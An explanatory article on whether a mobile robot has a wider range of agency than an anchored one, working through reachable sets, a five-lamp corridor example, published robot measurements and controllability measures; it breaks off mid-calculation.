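# Embodiment and range of agency: whether a mobile agent can achieve more than an anchored one, and how to measure it

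## The claim about anchored and mobile agents, and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and returns actions. Embodiment means having a body, which determines what an agent can sense, what it can do and how the world responds to it. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can handle only what comes within its reach, while the same arm on wheels can drive to the next bench. The bolted arm is an anchored agent, meaning that its body cannot change its location. The arm on wheels is a mobile agent because it can change its location by its own actions. It seems obvious that the mobile robot can achieve more, which easily suggests that it also has more agency. The study of embodiment and range of agency covers how a body affects what an agent can bring about, how to measure the difference between bodies, and whether such a measure grades agency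 or only power. Much of the material comes from robotics, control theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward, a numerical signal, as it can.

### Martin's factory floor

John D. Martin, then a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, made the comparison in a three-page paper, *Time to Take Embodiment Seriously* (2022). The passage about the robots takes up less than a paragraph. The workshop *Is the RL problem a suitable model of agency?* (2022) invited papers of one to three pages on a single question, with embodiment among the topics.

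Martin takes agency to be the potential to do something. Rocks, water and plumes of smoke have none, since they cannot sense the world or accomplish anything by themselves. An agent's potential depends on the interactions open to it, which depend on its body, because the body couples the agent to its surroundings. A robot arm on a mobile base can move to different locations, so it has the potential to accomplish more than an anchored one and therefore, "in some sense", has more agency. Martin generalises from this that agency has a range and is "not a simple binary property".

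Martin observes that the two robots have very different interactions open to them, then concludes that the mobile one can accomplish more, which doesn't follow from the difference alone. The inference seems safe if someone puts wheels under an arm and changes nothing else, because the arm can still stand where it stood and do what it did. But if the wheeled robot is a different machine with a shorter reach, the bolted arm can immediately do some things that the wheeled one cannot. Anyone who claims that the wheeled robot can accomplish more then has to explain how the gains weigh against the losses.

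Martin does not explain in what sense the mobile robot has more agency, and he gives no unit or procedure for ranking a third robot against the other two. He says early on that he will not adjudicate what it means to be an agent, and he uses the robots as an illustration in arguing for a different thesis, about how researchers design learning systems. His later work, *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026), uses formal definitions, but to study how much internal memory an agent can save when its surroundings keep a record for it, such as a visible trail. "Range of agency" is therefore best taken as a neutral name for how much an agent could bring about, before anyone has chosen a measure.

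### Where the body appears in reinforcement learning

Martin locates the body in two parts of the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the dynamics and the interface. The dynamics are the rules by which the agent and the world change together. They include the effects of an arm's mass and material, since the same motor command moves a heavy arm and a light one differently. The interface is the set of possible observations and the set of possible actions through which the agent and environment interact. A camera adds observations, and a driven wheel adds actions. (Martin's introduction equates the body with the interface alone, but his next section gives the fuller account.) Putting an arm on wheels changes both the interface and the dynamics. The robot can be sent new commands, and the old commands have new effects, because closing the gripper now picks up whatever lies where the robot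 is standing.

An agent's body can narrow its interface. In an example from Martin and colleagues, a camera delivers images of $n \times n$ pixels, but the robot can only handle $m \times m$, with $m$ smaller than $n$. They model this with a fixed function that maps the full signal to the part that reaches the agent, and they class the loss as a constraint of the agent's embodiment.

Martin contrasts two views of what the body contributes to decision making. On what he calls the informational view, which he takes to be everyday practice in the field, the body only supplies information from sensors and executes motor commands. For example, engineers feed a learning system a steady stream of camera images and build their own assumptions about how neighbouring pixels relate into its network, so the system works only where those assumptions hold. On the instrumental view, which Martin favours,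 the body does part of the deciding. His examples include two-legged machines that walk without sensors or motors, and crows that extend their abilities with tools.

The claim about the two robots does not depend on the instrumental view. Someone who regards a body as only a channel can still accept that wheels widen it. One could also accept everything Martin says about walking machines and still doubt that agency comes in amounts. The two theses appear in the same paper, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

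The textbooks also disagree on whether the body belongs to the agent. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, count only the decision-making entity as the agent and assign everything else to the environment, including the body with its sensors and actuators. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, similarly place whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside it, so a robot's motors and linkages are part of the environment. They add that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not the limit of its knowledge. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents and Environments*, include the body in the agent, which they define as a body and a controller that receives percepts from the body and sends commands back.

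If we take the narrower boundary literally, and the same program could run either robot on the factory floor, then bolting the robot down changes the program's environment but not the agent. The claim that the mobile robot has more agency would then describe an agent in a particular setting, and the same agent could have a lot of agency in one setting and little in another. With the wider boundary, the mobile robot and the anchored robot are two different agents. The choice of boundary doesn't affect how much each robot can bring about, only whether we attribute the greater agency to the mobile robot itself or to a program in a particular setting.

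### State, policy, horizon and reachable set

To compare bodies at all, one needs a way of writing down what an agent could do. In reinforcement learning, time usually runs in discrete steps. The environment is everything outside the agent with which it interacts, and at each step it is in some state. A state, in Sutton and Barto's sense, has to include everything about the past interaction that makes a difference to the future. The agent takes an action, and the dynamics give the probability of each possible next state:

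$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_t = s' \mid S_{t-1} = s,\ A_{t-1} = a\}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. Sutton and Barto's full version also includes the reward, which we can ignore as long as we are asking what an agent could do, not what it has reason to do.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to select its actions. It assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state or to every history of observations and actions. Range concerns what some policy could achieve with a given body, whether or not the agent follows that policy. A badly trained robot on wheels may get less done in a day than a well-trained one bolted in place, but this would not count against Martin's claim, which is about potential.

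The horizon is the number of time steps the agent is allowed. A task with a natural end, such as a game, has a built-in horizon. For other tasks, whoever makes the comparison has to choose one.

The reachable set is the set of all outcomes that some course of action can bring about within the horizon. The idea comes from control theory and robot motion planning. For a world without chance, with a starting state $s_0$ and a horizon of $T$ steps, and with states as the outcomes, it is

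$$R_T(s_0) = \{\, s : \text{some sequence of at most } T \text{ actions leads from } s_0 \text{ to } s \,\}$$

In *Reachable set*, a section of his textbook on planning, Steven M. LaValle defines the reachable set without a time limit and gives simple examples. A point on a plane that can move only right and up can reach a quadrant. A point that can move in any direction, at a speed of at most 1, can reach the whole plane. LaValle's *Time-limited reachable set* shows that, within a time limit $t$, this second point can reach only a disc of radius $t$ around its start.

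LaValle compares two cars, an example closer to the factory floor. The cars are identical except that one can only drive forwards and the other also has a reverse gear. Within any time limit, the car with reverse can reach every configuration (position and heading) that the forward-only car can, because it has all the same actions and one more. Martin's inference is safe in this form. But with unlimited time and an unlimited empty surface, the forward-only car can also reach every configuration, by driving along a circle, then straight, then along another circle, so the reverse gear adds no reachable configurations. A real difference between two bodies can therefore affect what they can reach in a short time without affecting what they can reach in a long time.

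LaValle's time-limited reachable set contains every state the agent can reach up to and including time $t$, whereas *Basics of Reachability Analysis* defines the set of states reachable at time $t$ itself. The two sets may differ for a body that cannot stand still. They are the same whenever the agent can stop and wait without anything changing, because it can then reach a state early and stay there until $t$.

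An agent's textbook description does not show its range. Sutton and Barto describe an anchored robot arm that picks things up and places them. Its actions might be the voltages at each joint, and its states the latest joint angles and velocities. They also describe a mobile robot that roams an office collecting empty cans. Its model has two states, battery high and battery low, and three actions: search, wait and recharge. The mobile robot can go anywhere in the building, but its model is far smaller because the modeller represents a whole tour of the office as the single action "search". A fair comparison has to describe both agents at the same level of detail, with the same list of possible outcomes.

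### Embodied and embedded

An embodied agent has a body, whereas an embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain embeddedness with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, can reason about and modify herself, and has no sharply defined input and output channels. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and point out that the leading theories of rational action mostly assume such agents.

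An agent can be embodied or embedded without being both. A trading program on a server has no robot body, but it is embedded because its hardware is part of the world whose prices it moves. A simulated robot has a body inside its simulation, but it is not embedded there because the program that controls it runs outside, where nothing in the simulation can damage it.

Not everyone uses the words this way. The textbook *Physical AI* (2026) stays close to the first sense. It uses "embodiment" to cover a system's mechanical structure, sensors, actuators, onboard computation and interfaces, which set some of the limits within which the system operates. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) use "embodiment" for what Demski and Garrabrant would call being embedded. Their fundamental condition is that the agent's sensors,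 policy and actuators are themselves part of the environment's state. They allow for intermediate cases, such as a simulated agent that must find a resource to keep its eyesight sharp, or one that can lose a limb.

Wheels change a robot's embodiment in the first sense. The bolted and wheeled robots are still equally embedded, since both stand on the factory floor and a falling crate could wreck either. Some limits follow from embeddedness alone, so they apply to both robots. For example, *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an embedded agent as an automaton that the environment's own dynamics simulate, and argues that the environment necessarily has greater capacity than any agent within it.

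### Five lamps in a corridor

This invented example is small enough to work through by hand. A corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, each with one lamp that starts off. Three robot arms start in cell 3, each tested alone in its own copy of the corridor. At each time step, an arm either waits or toggles one lamp within its reach. One of the arms can also use a step to move.

| Arm | Location | Actions available in one step |
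|---|---|---|
| Short bolted arm | always cell 3 | wait; toggle lamp 3 |
| Long bolted arm | always cell 3 | wait; toggle lamp 2, 3 or 4 |
| Roving arm | starts in cell 3 | wait; toggle the lamp in its own cell; move one cell left or right |

The roving arm cannot leave the corridor, so in cell 1 it can move only right and in cell 5 only left. It cannot move and toggle a lamp in the same step. Each arm can see all the lamps and knows which cell it is in. Nothing happens by chance, no lamp changes on its own, and nothing in the corridor can damage an arm or alter its reach. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, the arms are dualistic agents. They have bodies, but the example does not model them as part of the world.

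The outcome is the pattern of lamps when the horizon runs out. Five digits can record it, with 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one. Every arm begins at 00000, and lighting only lamp 3 gives 00100. There are $2^5 = 32$ conceivable patterns, the same for all three arms. The roving arm's final location is part of the state because it affects what the arm can do next, but it is not part of the outcome, because counting it would give the arm credit for merely standing somewhere else.

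The example has two bolted arms because "anchored" covers very different bodies. The roving arm is the short bolted arm without its bolts, so it has gained moves and lost nothing, like the car that gained a reverse gear. Compared with the long bolted arm, the roving arm gains movement but loses reach. Both have four actions to choose from in cell 3, but the long arm can toggle lamps 2 and 4 from there, while the roving arm would have to travel to them.

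Martin's claim leaves two questions open. One is whether the mobile agent's range is larger, which may depend on which anchored agent it is compared with, on the horizon, and on what is counted. The other is whether range is the same thing as agency. Martin first defines an agent as whatever receives observations and returns actions, and both of his robots fully meet this definition. He introduces the idea of having more agency only when he goes on to equate agency with the potential to do something. A reader who ties agency to the pursuit of goals could accept every measurement in the mobile robot's favour and still say that the two robots are equally agents and that the mobile one has more power.

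## How a body limits or widens what an agent can do

### The containment argument

An arm that gains wheels and loses nothing can still do everything it did when bolted down. A short proof makes this precise for the reachable sets of a bolted robot and a wheeled one, given three premises:

- The two robots start at the same spot, in the same world, with the same horizon.
- They have the same arm and sensors, so every command that works on the anchored robot also works on the mobile one, with the same effect.
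- The mobile robot can stay put at no cost.

Let the outcomes describe only the world outside the robots, as the lamp patterns do. Take any outcome $o$ in the anchored robot's reachable set. By definition, some sequence of at most $T$ actions brings $o$ about. Send the same sequence to the mobile robot. Both robots face the same situation before the first action. Whenever they face the same situation before an action, they also face the same situation after it, because the action has the same effect on both. So the mobile robot also ends with $o$, and since $o$ could be any outcome in the set,

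$$R_T^{\text{anchored}} \subseteq R_T^{\text{mobile}}$$

If the world involves chance, the mobile robot can run the anchored robot's policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions. Every outcome then has the same probability for both, so the mobile robot's best chance of achieving any outcome is at least as high as the anchored robot's.

The argument works without a measure of range, and any measure under which adding outcomes never lowers the score will rank the mobile robot at least as high as the anchored one. But the argument doesn't show that the mobile robot can do more, which would require at least one outcome that it can reach and the anchored robot cannot. In a locked cell barely larger than the robot, for example, wheels add no outcomes.

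In the corridor, the roving arm meets all three premises against the short bolted arm but fails the second against the long one.

### Where real robots break the premises

A vehicle can obstruct the arm mounted on it and so limit what the arm can do. *ALFRED* (2026) reports tests of three builds of a mobile plant-monitoring robot on the same 3,110,400 hand poses, each a position and an orientation. Of the poses within the arm's reach, 34.0% were usable on the first prototype, which had a cluttered frame, and 60.0% and 66.1% on the two later builds. A badly placed bench can also obstruct a bolted arm, so these figures don't measure the loss due to mobility itself. They show that a command that works on one robot may fail on another with an identical arm.

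Staying in place can also require an anchor. When a tool presses on a wall, the wall pushes back, and something has to hold the base still. Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues (2026), in *On Shaky Ground*, mounted industrial arms on two light wheeled carts and had them sand a wall panel. The controller advanced the tool relative to the cart, so if the cart rolled backwards, part of the advance was lost. With the wheels free, the arms delivered only 54–70% of the commanded 100 newtons. In the trials with camera tracking, the tool also drifted about 100 mm across the panel. Locking the wheels raised the force to 88–101% of the command, and in the two trials where the researchers locked them during contact, the drift stopped within about a second.

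An arm on free wheels delivered the full force at 25 newtons. A light mobile robot can therefore match a bolted one on gentle tasks and still fall short on forceful ones. Zhang and colleagues ran each condition only once, on carts without motors, and used locked wheels as a stand-in for an arm bolted to the floor, which they did not test. A powered base might also do better than a free-rolling cart by driving against the reaction force.

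Heavy payloads raise a similar problem, because an arm that leans out with one can tip its base over. In the team's simulations, the robot lost its balance when the combined load fell outside its wheels' area of support. Builders of mobile machining systems often solve this by making the vehicles heavy, which makes them harder to move and deploy.

A mobile robot loses precision by travelling. In *A comparative study on the accuracy & repeatability of mobile robotic platforms*, Nabi Pour, Pierce and colleagues (2026) used a laser tracker to measure where five commercial bases actually were after driving to a position. The median error ranged from 8.2 mm for a KUKA wheeled platform to 63.5 mm for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. A fifth base, which estimated its position only from wheel rotation, drifted too much for the researchers to calibrate. They quote errors of 0.01–0.2 mm for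 fixed arms and attribute the gap to mobility rather than to a defect.

A mobile robot that never leaves the bench doesn't have this problem, so the containment argument still holds for it. Once it drives away and comes back, it no longer stands exactly where the bolted robot stands, and the first premise is no longer true. The difference in position affects learned programs as well as fine measurements. *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* (2025) cites evidence that learned manipulation programs fail when the base stops outside the range of positions in their training data. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a household robot completed 71.7% of its tasks with a step that aligns the base before a grasp, and 60.0% without it.

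A mobile robot's tool can be positioned more accurately than its base, because the arm can correct some of the base's error. *A quantitative investigation for deployment of mobile collaborative robots in high-value manufacturing* (2024) puts the error of a KUKA KMR iiwa at under 2.5 mm at low speed, whereas inspection work requires 0.5 mm, and proposes letting the arm make the final adjustment. Such figures depend heavily on the test, as Nabi Pour and colleagues found a median error of 34.1 mm for a KMR. The arm can only correct an error that a sensor has detected. Nabi Pour and colleagues estimate that a laser tracker precise enough for the job costs £80,000–150,000, which can bring the price of a mobile installation close to that of a fixed one.

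A movable base can also make it easier to position a robot's hand. *A Framework for Combining Optimization-Based and Analytic Inverse Kinematics* (2026) compares ways of computing the joint angles that put a hand in a given pose. One standard method worked much better for an arm on a mobile base than for an arm on a table, probably because the base could directly correct small errors in position and heading.

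Driving takes time, but this affects only the outcomes that mobility adds, because the robot can stay where it is for the others. It could save time by working while it drives, but the motion of the base would then disturb the hand. *EMMa* (2026), a paper on tracked rescue robots, reports that in simulation one of the methods it compared grasped less reliably when the base moved faster than 0.6 metres per second.

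Energy is a more serious problem for the containment argument. A bolted arm can run on mains power indefinitely, while a robot that travels usually carries a battery. Nabi Pour and colleagues planned ten laps of a 5 m by 2 m rectangle for each base, but Spot's battery ran out after six laps, or 84 m. The robot had to stop at every corner while someone re-aimed a reflector, so standing probably used much of the charge. If the horizon is longer than the battery lasts, even a mobile robot that stays at the bench cannot copy everything a mains-powered one does, unless it can plug in there.

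### How much space a moving base adds

When the premises hold, geometry can show how much a moving base adds. Picture an arm that moves only in a horizontal plane, with two links of 1 m each and joints that turn freely. Its hand can reach every point within 2 m of its shoulder, a disc of

$$\pi \times 2^2 \approx 12.6 \text{ m}^2$$

Now let the shoulder slide along a straight rail 10 m long. The hand covers a strip 10 m long and 4 m wide, with half a disc at each end:

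$$10 \times 4 + \pi \times 2^2 \approx 52.6 \text{ m}^2$$

Sliding along the rail more than quadruples the area the hand can reach, but only if there is enough time. If the shoulder starts in the middle of the rail and moves at 0.5 metres per second, it can travel 1 m either way in two seconds, so the hand can reach only 20.6 m² (ignoring the time the arm itself needs). The shoulder needs ten seconds to bring any point in the full area within reach.

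A fixed arm with a reach of 4.1 m would cover the same 52.6 m². If it stands at the middle of the rail, it reaches 4.1 m to the side, compared with 2 m for the sliding arm, but the sliding arm reaches 7 m along the rail's direction. Neither region contains the other, so the two arms are equal only if area is the chosen measure. Comparing a fixed arm with the same arm mounted on a rail doesn't require that choice, because the region it reaches from the rail contains the region it reached before.

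A moving base can also let an arm reach points that would otherwise be too close to its shoulder. If the links are 1.5 m and 0.5 m long, the hand cannot get closer than 1 m to the shoulder, so a fixed arm covers a ring of only 9.4 m². On the rail, the shoulder can slide away from any point that is too close, so the arm again covers the full 52.6 m².

Moving the base, whether on the rail or on wheels, doesn't change how high the hand can reach, so a shelf above the plane of the arm stays out of reach. For this reason, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, gave their wheeled robot a telescopic lift with 430 mm of travel. The lift's top speed is 75 mm per second, so full travel takes nearly six seconds. They chose wheels and a lift over legs to keep the robot cheap and simple, and accepted that it would handle fewer kinds of terrain.

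### Capability maps

An arm may be able to reach a point without being able to work there. For example, a hand may be able to reach a door handle only from above, where it cannot turn it. Zacharias, Borst and Hirzinger (2007), in *Capturing robot workspace structure*, introduced the capability map to record this. The map divides the space around an arm into small cubes and shows the directions from which the hand can reach each one. *The Capability Map* gives the example of a bottle, which the hand can approach from only a narrow cone of directions near the edge of the workspace but from many more near the centre.

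To build such a map, a program tries a fixed number $N$ of evenly spread hand orientations in each cube and tests whether any setting of the joints achieves them. If $R$ of them work, the cube's score is

$$R_i = \frac{R}{N}$$

*HERON* (Dupoiron, Michaud and Roberge, 2026) maps a space 2.56 m across around a 1.3 m arm. It divides the space into about 2.1 million cubes, each 2 cm wide, with 50 orientations per cube, giving 105 million poses to test. About half of the cubes score zero.

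These maps show a benefit of mobility that the areas above don't measure. A mobile robot can move so that an object at the edge of its workspace lies near the centre, where the hand can approach it from more directions. Wheels therefore add poses even at points that the bolted arm could already reach. Zacharias and colleagues point out that an anchored arm can sometimes do the same by carrying the object to a better spot, but it can't do this with a closet. To open one, the hand has to follow the arc of the door, so they search the map for a place where the whole arc fits and park their robot so that the door's arc lies there.

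Mobile robots rarely use this freedom while they work, according to Dupoiron and colleagues, because they would need an up-to-date map of what they can reach among the obstacles around them. Calculating such a map exactly takes about 90 minutes. The team trained a neural network to predict it from a depth camera in 115 milliseconds on a computer carried by the robot. In the compressed version that runs on that computer, 95% of the map's cubes were within 3 steps of the exact calculation on a scale of 51 possible scores. The team checked the predictions against this calculation and knows of nobody who has tested a reachability map by having a real robot try poses among obstacles. Even a perfect map would cover only geometry. It would give a pose the same score whether the arm was bolted down or mounted on a rolling cart, even if only the bolted arm could press with 100 newtons there.

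### A measured comparison of fixed and mobile bases

*MobileManiBench* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the same simulated robot with and without a working base. The robot had one active arm with a gripper and was trained by reinforcement learning to open laptops, cabinets, faucets and tables, pull carts and pick up objects. An attempt succeeded if the robot grasped the object at the right point and brought that point to its goal within 300 time steps. The mobile robot started 1.0–1.5 m from the object along each horizontal axis. For the fixed condition, the researchers locked the base, started the robot closer, at 0.5–1.0 m along each axis, and trained it from scratch. The mobile robot succeeded in 82.8% of attempts and the fixed one in 25.4%.

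The mobile robot did better, as expected from the containment argument, since the fixed robot is the same machine with its base locked. This wasn't guaranteed, because success rates depend on what the trained programs learned to do, and a movable base gives them more joints to coordinate. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the fixed robot had to work from wherever it was placed, whereas an engineer would bolt an arm down in a spot that suits the task. A start at 1.0 m along both axes is about 1.4 m from the object, which is beyond the reach of the 1.3 m arm in Dupoiron and colleagues' study. The reward also had no term for energy use. So the experiment is good evidence that these tasks call for a movable base when the starting points are random, but it doesn't measure how much worse a well-placed fixed arm would do.

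### When body shape does the work of control

A body can carry out commands, but it can also produce useful motion without them. Martin distinguishes computational action, in which the learning system commands the motors, from morphological action, in which the body moves usefully through its own shape and mechanics. His main example is the passive dynamic walker, a two-legged walker with no motors. On a gentle downhill slope, gravity supplies the energy, each free leg swings forward like a pendulum, and the proportions of the legs and feet make the swing end in a stable step. In a motorised walker, a controller would have to time and drive these movements.

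Martin claims that morphological action can improve efficiency, but gives no energy figures. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) make a similar claim in *Position*, citing earlier robotics research which found that coupling control closely to the body's dynamics saves energy.

A passive walker can be efficient without having a wide range. It has no choice of actions, so from a given start its reachable set contains a single course of events. By Martin's definition it isn't an agent, since it receives no observations and returns no actions. Its mechanics can add to an agent's range only once someone adds a controller that can use them.

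A better-shaped body can widen what an agent can do by saving a resource that limits it. A robot with energy $E$ that uses $c$ per metre can reach a disc of radius $E/c$ on an open floor. If a better-shaped body halves $c$, the radius doubles and the area quadruples. If the robot is on mains power and has plenty of time, the same improvement saves electricity but adds no new outcomes.

Natural dynamics can also make up for weak motors. Martin mentions Mountain Car, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to roll back and forth to build momentum. The dynamics therefore widen the range of places the car can reach, even with no limit on energy.

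Bolts are another example of a body doing what a controller would otherwise have to do. They hold an arm steady against the force of its tool without sensing, computation or power, which Zhang and colleagues' free-rolling carts could not do. Similarly, the screw mechanism in the lift on Tao and colleagues' robot holds the load in place even when the power fails. Unbolting an arm therefore lets it move to new places, but also removes a mechanism that helped it work where it was.

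### Upkeep, damage and travel

All of these comparisons treat the body's condition as fixed. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that this is a mistake for physical agents, which drift towards terminal states unless they act to counter the drift. In a terminal state, the agent's sensors, actuators or decision-making no longer function, and no action it takes can get it out.

An embodied agent is part of its environment, so wear, damage and the loss of stored energy can change it. The time and energy needed to undo a change can serve as a measure of how irreversible it is. Restoring a smashed jar, for example, is harder than putting the lid back on an open one. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases, so a body can maintain its order only by continually exchanging energy with its surroundings. If the agent stops using energy for upkeep, its condition declines until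 it cannot recover.

The argument is conceptual and gives no rate of decline. The second law doesn't determine whether a robot lasts an hour or thirty years. Someone else may do the upkeep, as factory technicians do for a bolted arm. Christov-Moore and colleagues allow for this by defining terminal states relative to the agent. A robot whose battery dies in a warehouse aisle is in a terminal state because it can do nothing more for itself, even if a worker can push it to a charger.

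Energy limits how far away a mobile body can be useful. Nabi Pour and colleagues give Spot an average running time of 90 minutes. At 1 metre per second, that would take a robot at most 5.4 km from its charger, or 2.7 km if it has to come back. If working drains the battery as fast as walking, each minute of work reduces the 2.7 km by 30 m. A reachable set calculated without the return trip includes places from which the robot can't get back to its charger.

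Travel also exposes a robot to stairs, vehicles, wet floors and other hazards that an arm bolted in place never encounters. Damage reduces what the robot can do later, which is how Christov-Moore and colleagues describe vulnerability. They add that where an agent has been can limit where it can go, regardless of how much time it has. A wheeled robot that rolls off a loading dock may still work perfectly but have no way back to its bench.

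Mobility can also reduce these risks. An arm bolted to a bench cannot move away from a fire or a leaking pipe, and it depends on others to bring it power and spare parts. A mobile robot can drive to its charger. Wheels can therefore make a robot more or less likely to survive, depending on the hazards at the bench and along the route.

If the robot does travel, even small risks add up. Suppose that each trip carries a 1% chance of an accident that disables the robot for good. The probability that it still works after 100 trips is

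$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If a robot can start a task only after its hundredth trip, and has only a 37% chance of surviving that long, the task would still count the same in a list of reachable outcomes as one at the robot's own bench.

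## Counting reachable states and controllable variables

The most direct way to measure an agent's range is to list everything it can bring about within the horizon and count the entries. In the lamp corridor, the entries are lamp patterns. If $\ell(s)$ stands for the pattern in state $s$, the set of reachable patterns is

$$L_T = \{\, \ell(s) : s \in R_T(s_0) \,\}$$

where $R_T(s_0)$ is the set of reachable states, as before.

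### Lamp patterns step by step

The short bolted arm can leave lamp 3 dark or light it, so it can reach 2 patterns in one step, and more steps add none. The long bolted arm can reach 4 patterns in one step: all dark, or any one of lamps 2, 3 and 4 lit. It can reach 7 in two steps and all 8 combinations of its three lamps in three.

The roving arm has to spend steps on travel. Suppose a pattern has $k$ lit lamps, the furthest of them to the left of cell 3 is $a$ cells away, and the furthest to the right is $b$ cells away (with 0 for a side that has none). The quickest plan visits the nearer end first and then walks back past the start to the other end, so the pattern takes

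$$k + a + b + \min(a, b)$$

steps. Lamps 2, 3 and 4 together take $3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6$ steps, and all five lamps take $5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11$. Working through all 32 patterns in this way gives the counts below.

| Steps allowed | Short bolted arm | Long bolted arm | Roving arm | Roving arm's set against the long bolted arm's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | lies inside it |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 | lies inside it |
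| 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 | neither contains the other |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 12 | neither contains the other |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 15 | neither contains the other |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 18 | contains it |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 25 | contains it |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 32 | contains it |

The roving arm always does at least as well as the short bolted arm, as follows from the containment argument. With only one step, they do equally well because the roving arm can either move or toggle a lamp, but not both.

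Whether the roving arm can achieve more than the long bolted arm depends on the horizon. With one or two steps, the bolted arm can do everything the roving arm can and more. With three steps, each arm can produce 8 patterns, 6 of which they share. The bolted arm can also produce 01010 and 01110, while the roving arm can also produce 10000 and 00001. The counts are equal, but the bolted arm suits someone who needs the middle of the corridor lit, and the roving arm suits someone who needs a light at one end.

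An agent that can reach more states than another can also be unable to reach some that the other can. With five steps, the roving arm can make 15 patterns and the bolted arm 8, but the roving arm cannot light lamps 2, 3 and 4 together, which the bolted arm can. With six or more steps, the roving arm can make every pattern the bolted arm can, so its advantage no longer depends on how anyone values the patterns.

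The long-run count depends on the corridor as well as the arm, because wheels extend a robot's range only if there is something to change beyond the bolted robot's reach. If the corridor had only cells 2, 3 and 4, the roving arm and the long bolted arm would both end with the same 8 patterns, and the roving arm would never have more. In a corridor of 101 cells, the long bolted arm would still have 8 patterns, while the roving arm could eventually produce all $2^{101}$.

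### Setting lamps one at a time and together

We can count controllable variables instead of whole patterns. A variable is controllable if the agent can set it to any of its values within the horizon. Each lamp is a variable with two values. In three steps, the roving arm has time to light any one of the five lamps, and it can always leave a lamp dark, so it can control all five. The long bolted arm can control only three.

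An agent that can control each of five lamps may not be able to control all five at once. A group of variables is jointly controllable if the agent can produce every combination of their values. In three steps, the roving arm can jointly control lamps 2 and 3, or lamps 3 and 4, but no other pair and no group of three. The long bolted arm can jointly control all three of its lamps. The roving arm therefore has the higher score if we count lamps singly (5 versus 3), but the bolted arm has the higher score if we count the largest group each can jointly control (3 versus 2).

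This also explains how the two arms can tie at 8 patterns. The bolted arm's 8 are all the combinations of three lamps, whereas the roving arm's 8 are only some of the 32 combinations of five lamps. The roving arm needs five steps to control three lamps jointly (1, 2 and 3, or 3, 4 and 5), eight steps for four and eleven for all five.

Counting the variables an agent can control one at a time is suitable if the agent will get one request and doesn't know in advance what it will be, but if it may get several requests for the same deadline, it is more suitable to count what it can control together. A factory robot usually has to deliver a combination, such as a part in the right place and at the right angle, so counting variables that it can set only one at a time would overstate its usefulness.

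### Kalman's rank test

Real robots have positions and speeds instead of lamps, so there are infinitely many states to count. Control theory counts dimensions instead. The theory of controllability goes back to Rudolf Kalman and colleagues, as *Controllability Gramian Spectra of Random Networks* (2016) notes, and in its basic form it applies to linear systems:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t)$$

Here $x$ is a list of $n$ state variables, $u$ is the list of commands, the matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, and $B$ describes what the commands do to it. Starting from $x = 0$, the first command has passed through $A$ several times by the end, while the last has had only its direct effect:

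$$x(T) = B\,u(T-1) + AB\,u(T-2) + \dots + A^{T-1}B\,u(0)$$

The reachable states are therefore all the combinations of the columns of $B, AB, \dots, A^{T-1}B$. After $n$ steps, further powers of $A$ add no new directions. The agent can reach every state exactly when

$$\text{rank}\,[\,B,\ AB,\ \dots,\ A^{n-1}B\,] = n$$

Take a carriage on a rail, like the one that carried an arm in the earlier example. In each step its speed adds to its position and the motor's command adds to its speed. With position and speed as the two state variables,

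$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns $B$ and $AB$ are linearly independent, so the rank is 2. One motor can therefore set two variables jointly, but it needs two steps. Bolting the carriage down makes both $B$ and the rank zero.

The test also detects a lack of joint control. If two identical carriages receive the same command, each can go anywhere on its own rail, but they always move in step. The system has four state variables, but the matrix has rank 2. Even when the rank is less than $n$, it gives the number of dimensions the agent controls.

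The rank is seriously limited as a measure of range because it does not depend on how large the commands must be. A motor that could barely move the carriage would give the same rank as a strong one.

### The energy cost of reaching a state

The controllability Gramian adds the missing cost. For a horizon of $T$ steps it is the matrix

$$W_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k$$

If we measure energy as the sum of the squared commands, the least energy that takes the system from zero to a state $x_f$ in $T$ steps is

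$$E_{\min} = x_f^\top\, W_T^{-1}\, x_f$$

provided that the agent can reach every state, so that the inverse exists. The Gramian has the same rank as Kalman's matrix once $T$ is at least $n$. *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics* (2014) connects the two in this way, and also describes the ellipsoid in the state space that the Gramian defines. The states that an agent can reach with a fixed energy budget fill such an ellipsoid.

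For the carriage, the Gramians after two and three steps are

$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

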